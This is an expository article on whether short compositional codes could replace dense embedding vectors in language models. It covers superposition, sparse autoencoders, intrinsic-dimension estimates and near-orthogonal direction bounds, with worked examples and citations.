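# Whether Short Compositional Codes Can Replace Dense Embedding Vectors, and How Many Features a Representation Can Use

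## Embedding vectors, features and codes

An embedding vector is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent a piece of its input, such as a word, a word in its context, or a whole document. In large language models, the list usually has thousands of entries. The vector is dense, meaning that nearly all the entries are nonzero, and individual entries need not mean anything by themselves. An alternative is a compositional code, which describes each item by a short list of choices from a shared stock of parts, much as a postal address identifies a house by town, street and number. Whether such codes could replace dense vectors depends on what information the vectors contain and how the rest of the model extracts it.

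### Where a model uses vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of V tokens. It then looks up each token's row in the vocabulary table, a learned matrix with one vector of d numbers per token, where d is the width. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the table has about 410 million entries. The token "bank" has the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

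The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two further vectors to the one it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic in this form:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. After any layer, the vector at a position is the original table row plus everything the layers so far have added. This sum is the token's internal state, and it depends on context, so "bank" beside "river" has a different vector from "bank" beside "loan".

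The output head follows the last layer. It is a matrix that turns the final internal state into one score for each possible next token, and each score is the dot product of the state and one row of the matrix. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) divides a model at this point into a backbone that produces context vectors and a linear head that must reconstruct the next-token probabilities from them. Some models reuse the vocabulary table as their output head, so changing one also changes the other.

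The fourth place is document search, where a model, often a separate one, turns each passage into a single vector and stores it. A query gets a vector too, and the search returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector.

The requirements for a replacement would differ in each place. The vocabulary table is fixed once training ends, so a code has to reproduce only its V rows. Internal states can't be listed in advance, because the model computes new ones for every text, and the later layers must be able to work with whatever replaces them. In the output head, a small error can change which token scores highest. A search system only has to keep its results in the right order, but it may have to do so over many millions of documents.

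Evidence about one of these places does not always apply to the others either. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the theory of how models arrange information in vectors mostly concerns the last layer, just before the output head, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest arrangement in the middle layers, a mismatch nobody has yet explained.

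### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a representation records, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people can understand count, the definition excludes anything a model has discovered and people have not. They preferred the third definition, though they granted that it is slightly circular. Under this definition, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote one neuron, meaning a unit that outputs a single number. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the loose usage to real disagreement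 about the right level for analysing a network.

The choice of feature can decide the result of an experiment. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers used a linear classifier to read from the model's internal states whether a square held a black or a white piece, and it was right 62 to 75% of the time. When they instead had the classifier predict whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%, because the model represented the board in those terms.

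Let n be the number of features a representation can record, and let k be the number of active features, those present in a given input. The features are sparse when k is far smaller than n. There is good reason to expect sparse features in language, since a model may represent people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and the features for those people are zero in nearly every text.

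Features usually do not each have their own coordinate in the vector. One harmless cause is rotation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features on two perpendicular axes. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate responds to both features, but no information is lost, because rotating back restores the original. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an arbitrary invertible transformation to word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the model's behavior. The coordinates of word vectors therefore have no special status. The better unit is the feature direction, which is the vector added to an internal state when the feature is present.

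The linear representation hypothesis turns this into an equation. An internal state x is a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its value on the present input, zero if the feature is absent. The route from text to the values zᵢ may be as complicated as one likes; only the last step, from values to vector, is linear. The best-known illustration is arithmetic on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It is a less general law than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues cite one set of word vectors, GloVe, that scored 75% on such analogies and then fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

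### Adding features and reading them

That features add up linearly does not mean that a linear operation can get them out again. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as two separate hypotheses. A linear readout estimates zᵢ by one dot product of x with a probe vector bᵢ. Putting the sum for x into that product gives

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

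The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, the error from other active features. A perfect readout needs bᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ = 0 for every other feature j.

The feature directions do not need to be perpendicular for this to work. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A text with both features has the vector (1.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own direction gives 1.6 instead of 1. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy" and gives the correct value, 1. Every feature has such a probe as long as n is no larger than d and no direction is a linear combination of the others.

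When n exceeds d, linear probes cannot read every feature perfectly. Storing more features than dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called superposition. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features z₁ and z₂ in one dimension. Each is on or off independently with the same probability, and the vector is the single number x = z₁ − z₂. A decoder that reads a positive x as the first feature, a negative x as the second and zero as neither fails only when both are on. If each is on in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000. But a linear readout explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Garg and colleagues proved that this gap persists at scale, with linear decoding needing substantially more dimensions than nonlinear decoding.

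The equation may hold for only part of a real model. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, all features are linear directions; under the weak form, some are. Lee and colleagues report counterexamples to the strong form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, and object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute because it allows exceptions. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data behind each claim, and whether it concerns what can be read from a vector or what the model uses. Reading a feature from a vector doesn't show that the model uses it; testing that requires changing the vector and observing the output.

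### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained model nobody knows the directions aᵢ beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a network that looks for them by rebuilding internal states from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model of the company Anthropic. The encoder computes one activation for each dictionary entry,

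fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where uᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ is now a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative results by zero. The decoder then forms a reconstruction x̂ out of the active entries:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction that belongs to entry i, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many internal states, of the loss

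‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (the sum of fᵢ(x)‖wᵢ‖ over all entries)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty doesn't use the number of active entries directly because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a count has zero slope almost everywhere and so provides no useful gradient for training. Including the length ‖wᵢ‖ prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and stretching every direction to compensate, which would leave the output unchanged.

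The decoder has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with wᵢ as an estimate of aᵢ. The encoder is a linear readout with a cut-off. A sparse autoencoder therefore assumes that features add and that something close to a dot product can find them. In sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million entries, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues call the entries features, but "latent" is the safer word because an entry may or may not match a feature that the model uses.

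### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if it has one computing element for each entity, and contrasted it with schemes that have no such one-to-one match. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the range between the two. Olah (2023), in a work also titled *Distributed Representations*, uses Thorpe's example to argue that "distributed" covers two quite different strategies.

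Four shapes in four colours give sixteen possible objects. Each neuron is either on or off, and a local code has one neuron for each object. This takes many neurons, but the code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without mixing up their shapes and colours. A later neuron can also select any group of objects with a weighted sum. For example, it can detect red by adding up the four neurons for red objects. This linear readout works even though the code has no separate feature for red, so reading out a property linearly does not prove that the code has a separate feature for it.

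A compositional code for four shapes and four colours uses eight neurons, one for each shape and each colour, and every object activates two of them. What a later layer learns about red from circles also applies to squares. However, a red circle together with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle together with a red square, so the code cannot distinguish these pairs. A later neuron also cannot respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. The weights for black, white, circle and triangle add up to the same total for both pairs, so no threshold can separate them.

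The dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Olah calls this maximal superposition. It works even if the objects have nothing in common. But if patterns are assigned to objects arbitrarily, most of the colours and shapes cannot be picked out by a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Two objects shown together may also produce the pattern of a third (0101 and 0011 combine to 0111).

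Olah rejects the view that the three codes, ordered by size, are each more distributed than the last. The compositional code reduces the number of neurons by describing objects through independent properties. The dense code reduces it by letting unrelated items share neurons, and it again represents "red triangle" as one indivisible item. Using more of one method leaves less capacity for the other. With m on-off units there are 2^m patterns. If n features may occur in any combination, the code must distinguish 2^n cases, so n can be at most m. If only one item occurs at a time, the same units can represent 2^m items, though retrieving them takes a nonlinear step.

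Sparsity eases the conflict. If at most two of 1,000 features are active together, there are 500,501 possible cases, and 19 binary units are enough to tell them apart because they have 524,288 patterns. If the features could combine freely, they would need 1,000 units. These figures only count patterns, and the features may still be hard to read from the code. Thorpe also described a mixed code, in which two neurons together stand for green and two others for square. Colours share neurons with other colours in this code, which loses little because an object has only one colour.

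The competition has different effects in the four places where models use vectors. A vocabulary table is used to look up one token at a time, and 17 bits are enough to distinguish 100,000 tokens. An internal state must represent many features at once, which dense packing handles less well.

### Readable parts and three views

The difference between compositional codes and overlapping directions matters in practice for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks. A person can understand a compositional code by learning its n parts instead of an exponential number of combinations. With overlapping directions, the parts must first be separated, and until then even simple checks are unreliable. For example, Elhage and colleagues describe testing whether an input's vector resembles those of known deceptive texts. Under superposition, unrelated features can raise the similarity.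 They also hope for a complete list of a model's features, which would help to show that some harmful behaviour is absent.

A short code is not necessarily readable, as the four-neuron code shows. The same is true of the codes used for vocabulary tables. *ADE* (2026) describes a family of methods that build word vectors from shared, reusable components, often kept in codebooks, small sets of vectors from which each code selects entries. Eight codebooks of sixteen vectors allow about 4.3 billion combinations at 32 bits per token. Training chooses those vectors to serve the model or to rebuild an existing table, so none of them has to mean "red" or "plural".

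There are three competing views of dense vectors. The first is that a space of thousands of dimensions is too large to sample or store, so short codes built from shared parts should be able to replace them. The second is that dense vectors are already compact codes, because many features share each dimension, so a shorter code would lose some information. Sceptics about features hold the third view, and doubt that there is a definite number of them. One reason is that the count depends on how we treat a shape such as a circle of weekdays. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah allows that such a shape may count as one feature with several dimensions, but notes that treating each point on it as a feature would make the set infinite. The advocates of short codes and of dense vectors disagree about how much of a vector the model needs, and about whether a replacement must keep every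 combination of features or only tell items apart. Both disagree with the sceptics about whether "how many features?" has an answer before someone has decided what counts as a feature and who or what will read it.

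## The case for short codes: the space is too large to sample or store

The argument for short codes starts from the size of the space in which a model's vectors lie. At its strongest it has five premises:

1. A vector with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so there are 2^65,536 possible vectors.
2. A model can learn how to treat a region of this space only from examples in or near it. Splitting each axis in two already gives 2^4,096 cells, or about 10^1233, whereas a large training run has roughly 10^13 tokens.
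3. No machine could store a separate entry for each cell.
4. Models work well all the same, so the vectors they use must lie in a tiny part of the space.
5. A short code is enough to say where in that part a vector lies, and inputs have enough in common for the codes to draw on shared parts.

Therefore, short codes built from shared parts can do the work of dense vectors.

Parts of this argument have been published. In *The blessing of dimensionality* (2026), an exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jonathan Falk recalls 50 years of work on problems whose space was "simply too vast to explore". But he draws the opposite conclusion about language models, arguing that a space of some 14,000 dimensions is so empty that a model can distinguish very small differences in meaning. *Learning K-way D-dimensional Discrete Codes* (2018) comes closer to the case for short codes. It criticizes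 one-hot codes, which have one coordinate for each of N symbols and so use only N of 2^N possible patterns, a share that approaches zero as N grows. The paper instead proposes short codes, such as 5-1-3-7 for "cat" and 5-1-3-9 for "dog". The criticism of one-hot codes does not carry over directly to dense vectors, because their coordinates can take many values and similar words can already have similar vectors.

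### Covering a ball with smaller balls

The number of cells depends on how one cuts the axes. We can avoid this choice by using the covering number of a set, which is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain every point in it. The covering number of the unit ball in d dimensions is at least (1/ε)^d. A ball of radius ε has ε^d times the volume of the unit ball, so N such balls can cover the unit ball only if Nε^d is at least 1.

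With 4,096 dimensions and a radius of one half, the bound is again 2^4,096. Even with balls of 99% of the original radius, covering the unit ball takes more than 7 × 10^17 of them, tens of thousands of times the number of training tokens. This exponential growth is the usual meaning of the "curse of dimensionality".

The same mathematics shows the potential benefit of short codes. The logarithm of a covering number is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a point to a given accuracy. The shortest code that can locate any point in a 20-dimensional unit ball to within 0.01 has between 133 and 173 bits. In 4,096 dimensions, it has more than 27,000. How short a code can be therefore depends heavily on how many dimensions a model's vectors actually occupy.

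### Measuring the dimension of a cloud of points

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of independent variables that can describe the set locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in three-dimensional space. The most common way to estimate this number for language models is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*.

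For each point, TwoNN takes the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the next nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. Suppose the points lie in a set of intrinsic dimension q and have about the same density throughout this small neighbourhood. Then the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball of radius r₂/t has a share t^(−q) of that volume, so

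probability that μ > t = t^(−q)

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. On a plane this is true for a quarter of them, and in 20 dimensions for about one in a million. The method's main attraction is that the density of the points cancels out of μ, the ratio of the second distance to the first. The estimate of the dimension q is the number of points divided by the sum of log μ over all of them. If the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 20.

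Facco and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can ruin the fit. For a heavy-tailed set in 20 dimensions, this correction changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. The method gave 2.01 for a rolled sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. For 598 pictures of a face in different poses and lighting, it gave 3.5, against an accepted value of 3. Each picture had 4,096 brightness values, the same number of coordinates as the vectors in the argument above.

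### What the measurements found in language models

Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are also far below the models' width. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ran Wikipedia passages through six models of the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and collected about 1,800 internal states per layer. The TwoNN estimate rose towards the middle layers and then fell, with a peak between 19.2 and 22.1 in all six models, even though their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. In the wider models, the peak was only about 1% of the width. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) extends the pattern to models with widths above 3,500. For 50,000 Wikipedia sequences, the intrinsic dimension was orders of magnitude smaller than the width and again peaked in the middle layers.

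In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension around each token separately. They sampled 60,000 last-layer states, found the 128 nearest neighbours of each, and applied TwoNN within that group. For RoBERTa-base, which has width 768, the median on a set of dialogues was near 7, and half of the tokens fell between about 5.5 and 8. For BERT, the average was 9.94. It fell to 7.25 after one epoch of training on emotion recognition, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. The estimates depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size, and the researchers warn against comparing them between architectures, so the lower values for RoBERTa don't show that it is simpler than BERT.

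The estimated dimension also depends on which points are included in the cloud. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) explains that an image gives one vector per layer, whereas a text gives one per token, and some studies keep only the state at the last token. Mabrok pooled tokens from many passages. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) treated each text as a separate cloud and found dimensions of about 5 to 15 with the models Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa. Scientific prose averaged around 8 and creative or opinion writing around 10.5. These studies measured different things, but none found a dimension anywhere near the width.

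The exact values are less certain. Covering a 20-dimensional ball takes at least 2^20 (about a million) balls of half its radius. With a sample of 1,800 states, more than 99% of such a ball would be farther than half a radius from any sampled point. "Nearest neighbours" in Mabrok's sample may therefore be far apart, and the estimate may miss finer structure.

The choice of scale can also change the estimated intrinsic dimension. Facco and colleagues took points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. With about 1,000 points, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2, but the estimate rose as more points brought neighbours close enough for the noise to matter. In *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) add that curvature can inflate the estimate at large scales. They consider an intrinsic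 dimension misleading unless its scale is given. In a language model, small variations may not be noise. Mabrok found that the top two next tokens' scores differed by less than 0.5 at 40 to 51% of positions, so the best token was less than 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. A code that dropped small variations could change the prediction at many of these positions.

The evidence for low dimension comes from measurements of a model's internal states. It is weaker evidence about the vocabulary table, where a short code would be easiest to install. Mabrok cites statistical tests in which the rows of vocabulary tables did not fit a smooth low-dimensional shape.

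### Learning does not require a visit to every cell

The premise about sampling is false as a general rule. Suppose a model must learn the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the input (1, 0) gives 3 and the input (0, 1) gives 5, the weights are 3 and 5. The output for (40, −7) must then be 120 − 35 = 85, although no example was near that point. With 4,096 coordinates, 4,096 independent examples determine the weights. Noise raises the number of examples needed, but that number still grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, not the number of cells. A training run of 10^13 tokens has over two billion tokens for each coordinate.

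For vectors with d coordinates, a sample of order d log d vectors is enough to estimate the whole pattern of correlations between coordinates to a fixed relative error, provided that no vectors are much longer than is typical. When d is 4,096, that pattern covers more than eight million pairs of coordinates.

The curse of dimensionality does apply to a function whose value in each cell is unrelated to its values elsewhere, because no method could learn such a function without sampling the cells. Language models apply the same learned matrices to every vector, so they are not lookup tables, though they are not linear maps either and no equally simple count exists for them. Gelman makes a related point about statistics in *The blessing of dimensionality*. In practice the dimensions have a structure, as when a spectrum consists of readings at 100 ordered wavelengths, and having 100 readings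 is better than having 50.

This also weakens the fourth premise. If a model can work in regions its training data didn't cover, its success doesn't prove that its vectors lie in a tiny part of the space. That claim has to rest on the measurements of intrinsic dimension.

### Storage grows with the number of vectors

A computer stores only the vectors it needs, however large the space is. One vector of 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bytes. Doubling the number of coordinates squares the number of cells in the space, from about 10^1233 to 10^2466, but only doubles the storage per vector. Most internal states don't need long-term storage, because the model computes them afresh for each text.

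Storage can still be a good reason to want shorter codes. A search system with 100 million passages would need about 0.8 terabytes for its vectors, and codes a tenth as long would save about 90% of that. This saving depends on the number of items stored, not on the number of possible vectors (2^65,536).

A representation can leave most of its space empty without being wasteful. With eight codebooks of sixteen vectors, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would use only 0.002% of the possible combinations, so a short code would also leave nearly all of its space empty. Unused patterns can even help correct errors. If a sender repeats each bit three times, only two of the eight possible triples are valid, so the receiver can correct any single flipped bit. Falk makes a similar point about keeping small differences apart.

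### A low local dimension may not give a short code

Intrinsic dimension counts the ways a vector can vary near a given point, not the bits needed to identify that point. For example, the corners of a 4,096-dimensional cube are isolated points, so the set of corners has an intrinsic dimension of zero, but identifying one corner takes 4,096 bits.

Curved sets cause a different difficulty. A path could run in straight lines from (1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, …), then to (0, 0, 1, …), and so on through all 4,096 coordinates. Its local dimension is one, and a single number, the distance travelled, identifies any point on it. But the path turns through thousands of directions, so adding up a few fixed directions in varying amounts cannot rebuild it. This does not rule out joining many small projections into the whole. The code is short only because the decoder is large, since it needs the full list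 of corners to turn the distance back into a vector.

Real models show signs of such curvature. Pedashenko and colleagues estimate that texts with a local dimension of about 10 extend through 60 to 100 linear dimensions. Their evidence is indirect, because they found that a text's intrinsic dimension correlated most strongly with the share of variance captured by its 60 or so leading directions, which does not measure how many directions a model needs. The estimate is still a reason not to treat the local dimension as the length of a code.

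Sparse features could produce the same combination of low local dimension and large overall extent. If 20 features are active in an input, small changes in their values move the internal state in only 20 directions. Another input may have a different 20. If there are a million possible features, naming the 20 active ones takes about 338 bits, plus some more for their values. The directions of all million features may span all 4,096 dimensions. A local dimension of 20 is therefore compatible with the view that dense vectors are already compact codes.

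This example supports part of the argument, since most of the space is unused and a few hundred bits may be enough to describe a state that now takes 65,536. But a decoder would need the directions of all million features, which is about four billion numbers, or ten times as many as in a vocabulary table of 100,000 tokens at the same width. Somebody would also have to find those directions, and knowing the size of the space doesn't help with that.

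Computing with the codes is harder still. Each layer of a transformer adds new vectors to the internal state, which takes 4,096 additions per dense vector. The sum of two coded vectors generally has no exact code of its own, so the model would have to search for a close one after every addition. It could instead decode the vectors before each step, but it would then still do all the dense arithmetic and save only storage.

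## The case for dense vectors: many features share each dimension

In the earlier example, a model has a million possible features, and 20 of them are active in a given text. A list with one number per feature would be 244 times as long as a vector of width 4,096. If the model stores the sum of the 20 feature directions in such a vector, the vector is already a compressed form of the list. This is the superposition view of dense vectors. Its proponents agree that inputs are sparse and have parts in common, but they think dense vectors already exploit this. Because few features are present at once, features can share dimensions with only a small loss of accuracy.

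A dense vector keeps the arithmetic simple, though it is not the shortest possible description. A layer can add a feature by adding its direction and detect one with a dot product and a threshold, without decoding anything first. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network is a noisy simulation of a much larger one, in which each feature would have its own neuron.

### A small network that learns to share

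Earlier writers had proposed superposition, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration in a trained network, so they built one. They generated the data themselves, which meant that they knew the features in advance. Each input is a list of n values, z₁ to zₙ. A value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a vector x of d numbers, with d smaller than n, by adding up the feature directions aᵢ, each multiplied by its value zᵢ. It then tries to rebuild every value:

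ẑᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · x + βᵢ)

Training sets the directions aᵢ and the numbers βᵢ. This is a "tied" autoencoder, because the same direction aᵢ writes feature i into the vector and reads it out again. The loss is the average over many inputs of

I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + I₂(z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + Iₙ(zₙ − ẑₙ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers gave to feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the d most important features at right angles and drops the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on sparsity. Given five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network again kept only two features. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

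This is because sparse inputs seldom contain two features at once. If each of five features is present 10% of the time, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have exactly one, and only 8% have more. The inputs with one active feature therefore matter most. On those inputs, negative interference causes no error because the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. A negative βᵢ also removes small positive interference. It lowers the readings of features that are present too, but longer directions can make up for that.

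The switch to sharing is abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the network can keep either feature alone or store both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each option and trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity. In both the calculation and the experiment, the best option changed suddenly as importance and sparsity crossed a boundary.

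Features in real text are not independent, so the researchers also varied which ones occurred together. The trained network placed features that often co-occurred at right angles if there was room and side by side otherwise. With still less room, it stored only the sum of two such features and lost the difference between them. Features that rarely co-occurred tended to interfere with each other, often pointing in opposite directions. The number of features that fit therefore depends on which ones appear together as well as how often each appears.

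Sharing dimensions also made the networks more vulnerable to small changes in their input. The researchers looked for the changes that would damage the output most, limiting their size to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show both how sharing works and how it fails. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

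a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with value t, the dot products of the vector with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, which recovers all three features exactly for every t. The arrangement fails when all three features have the same value. The directions then add up to zero, so the vector is the same as for an empty input, and, as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can tell the two apart.

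When two features are active, the result depends on the decoder. If their values are 1 and 0.4, the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU outputs 0.8 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The vector still determines both values. Subtracting the lowest dot product from all three and multiplying by 2/3 gives 1, 0.4 and 0. This rule is exact whenever at most two features are active and no value is negative.

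*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses red, green and blue as the three features. Adding the same amount of all three to a mixture leaves its vector unchanged, so a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), has the same vector as a medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3). If we allow mixtures of at most two colours, each vector stands for only one mixture, but the code cannot represent salmon or white.

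Five features in the plane interfere more, because neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. When a feature and one neighbour are both fully present, taking the dot product along the feature's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). When only the neighbour is present, the result is 0.31 instead of 0, and a negative βᵢ is needed to remove this interference.

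### Fractions of a dimension

How much of a dimension does each feature get? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / (the sum of (aᵢ · aⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself)

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the 120-degree arrangement, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacity is 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon. The capacities of all features add up to at most d. Three features at 2/3 add up to 2, as do five at 2/5, so each arrangement uses both dimensions of the plane. Capacity describes how features share the available dimensions, but it does not measure how accurately a decoder can read each feature.

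Elhage and colleagues measured the same quantity, under the name "dimensionality", in networks with 400 equally important features and a width of 30. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Capacity per feature | Shape formed by the directions |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron |
| 2/3 | triangle |
| 1/2 | opposite pair |
| 2/5 | pentagon |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees) |

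Different shapes lay in perpendicular parts of the space, so features in one did not interfere with features in another. Doubling the width doubled the number of features the network stored. The researchers thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably in part a peculiarity of their model. Results from Scherlis and colleagues partly support that suspicion. Their network squares its internal values instead of applying a ReLU, and its features formed one large block with much less structure. Features shared dimensions in both networks, so that finding is more robust than the shapes.

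Scherlis and colleagues also worked out which features share dimensions. When the loss is at its minimum, a small increase in capacity would reduce it equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. More important features get a whole dimension, and the least important get none. In their network, sharing reduces the loss only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. For values that average zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be +1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1/p, so such features can share dimensions only if each is present in less than a third of inputs.

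### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

These networks have at most a few hundred features. For large models, the case for dense vectors relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space, which has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. Let the overlap of two directions of length 1 be the size of their dot product, ignoring its sign. The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap among n directions, when n exceeds d:

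largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The proof uses the n-by-n table of all the dot products. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, so the squares of all the entries add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries shows that the average squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest overlap is at least the square root of this average. The three directions at 120 degrees meet this bound exactly, with an overlap of 1/2.

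When n is much larger than d, random directions have nearly the lowest possible average squared overlap. Two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, and the minimum in the Welch bound approaches the same value.

Bounding the largest overlap between any two vectors takes a separate argument, and lecture notes from the University of Washington give a short one. If each coordinate of n vectors is set to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, the dot product of any two vectors is the average of d random signs, and the probability that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so when n is at most e^(dμ²/4), the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below 1, and some set of coin tosses keeps every overlap at or below μ. For a fixed μ, the number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with the width d.

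Cai and Jiang (2011) proved in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* that the largest overlap between any two of n random directions in d dimensions is close to 2√(ln n / d) when ln n is small compared with d. For one given direction, the largest overlap with any other is typically about √(2 ln n / d).

| Directions | Width | Welch minimum for the largest overlap | Random: a direction's worst neighbour | Random: worst pair of all |
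|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | 768 | 0.035 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The top row has ten trillion directions, about one for every token in a large training run. They overlap less than 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions do, because overlap falls with the width itself and rises only with the logarithm of the number of directions.

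We can reduce the largest overlap between any two directions by drawing random directions one at a time and discarding any that overlaps one already accepted by more than 0.09. In 8,192 dimensions, each accepted direction rules out less than one part in 10^13 of all possible directions, so we can accept at least 10^13 before running out.

Nobody knows the best arrangement, since finding it is a form of the unsolved problem of packing spheres in high dimensions. But its possible gain over random directions is limited. Garg and colleagues use a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, which shows that n directions with overlaps of at most μ need at least a constant times ln n / (μ² ln(1/μ)) dimensions. Random directions need about 4 ln n / μ², so the best arrangement can reduce the number of dimensions by at most a factor of ln(1/μ), apart from a constant. For an overlap of 0.1, ln(1/μ) is about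 2.3.

Writers on superposition usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any n points in a space of any dimension, if d is larger than 8 ln n / ε², some linear map takes the points into d dimensions and multiplies every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For instance, 10,000 pictures of a million pixels each fit into about 7,000 dimensions with an error of at most 10% in the squared distances, and ten million pictures fit into about 13,000. When the points are the origin and n perpendicular unit vectors, the map yields n nearly perpendicular vectors.

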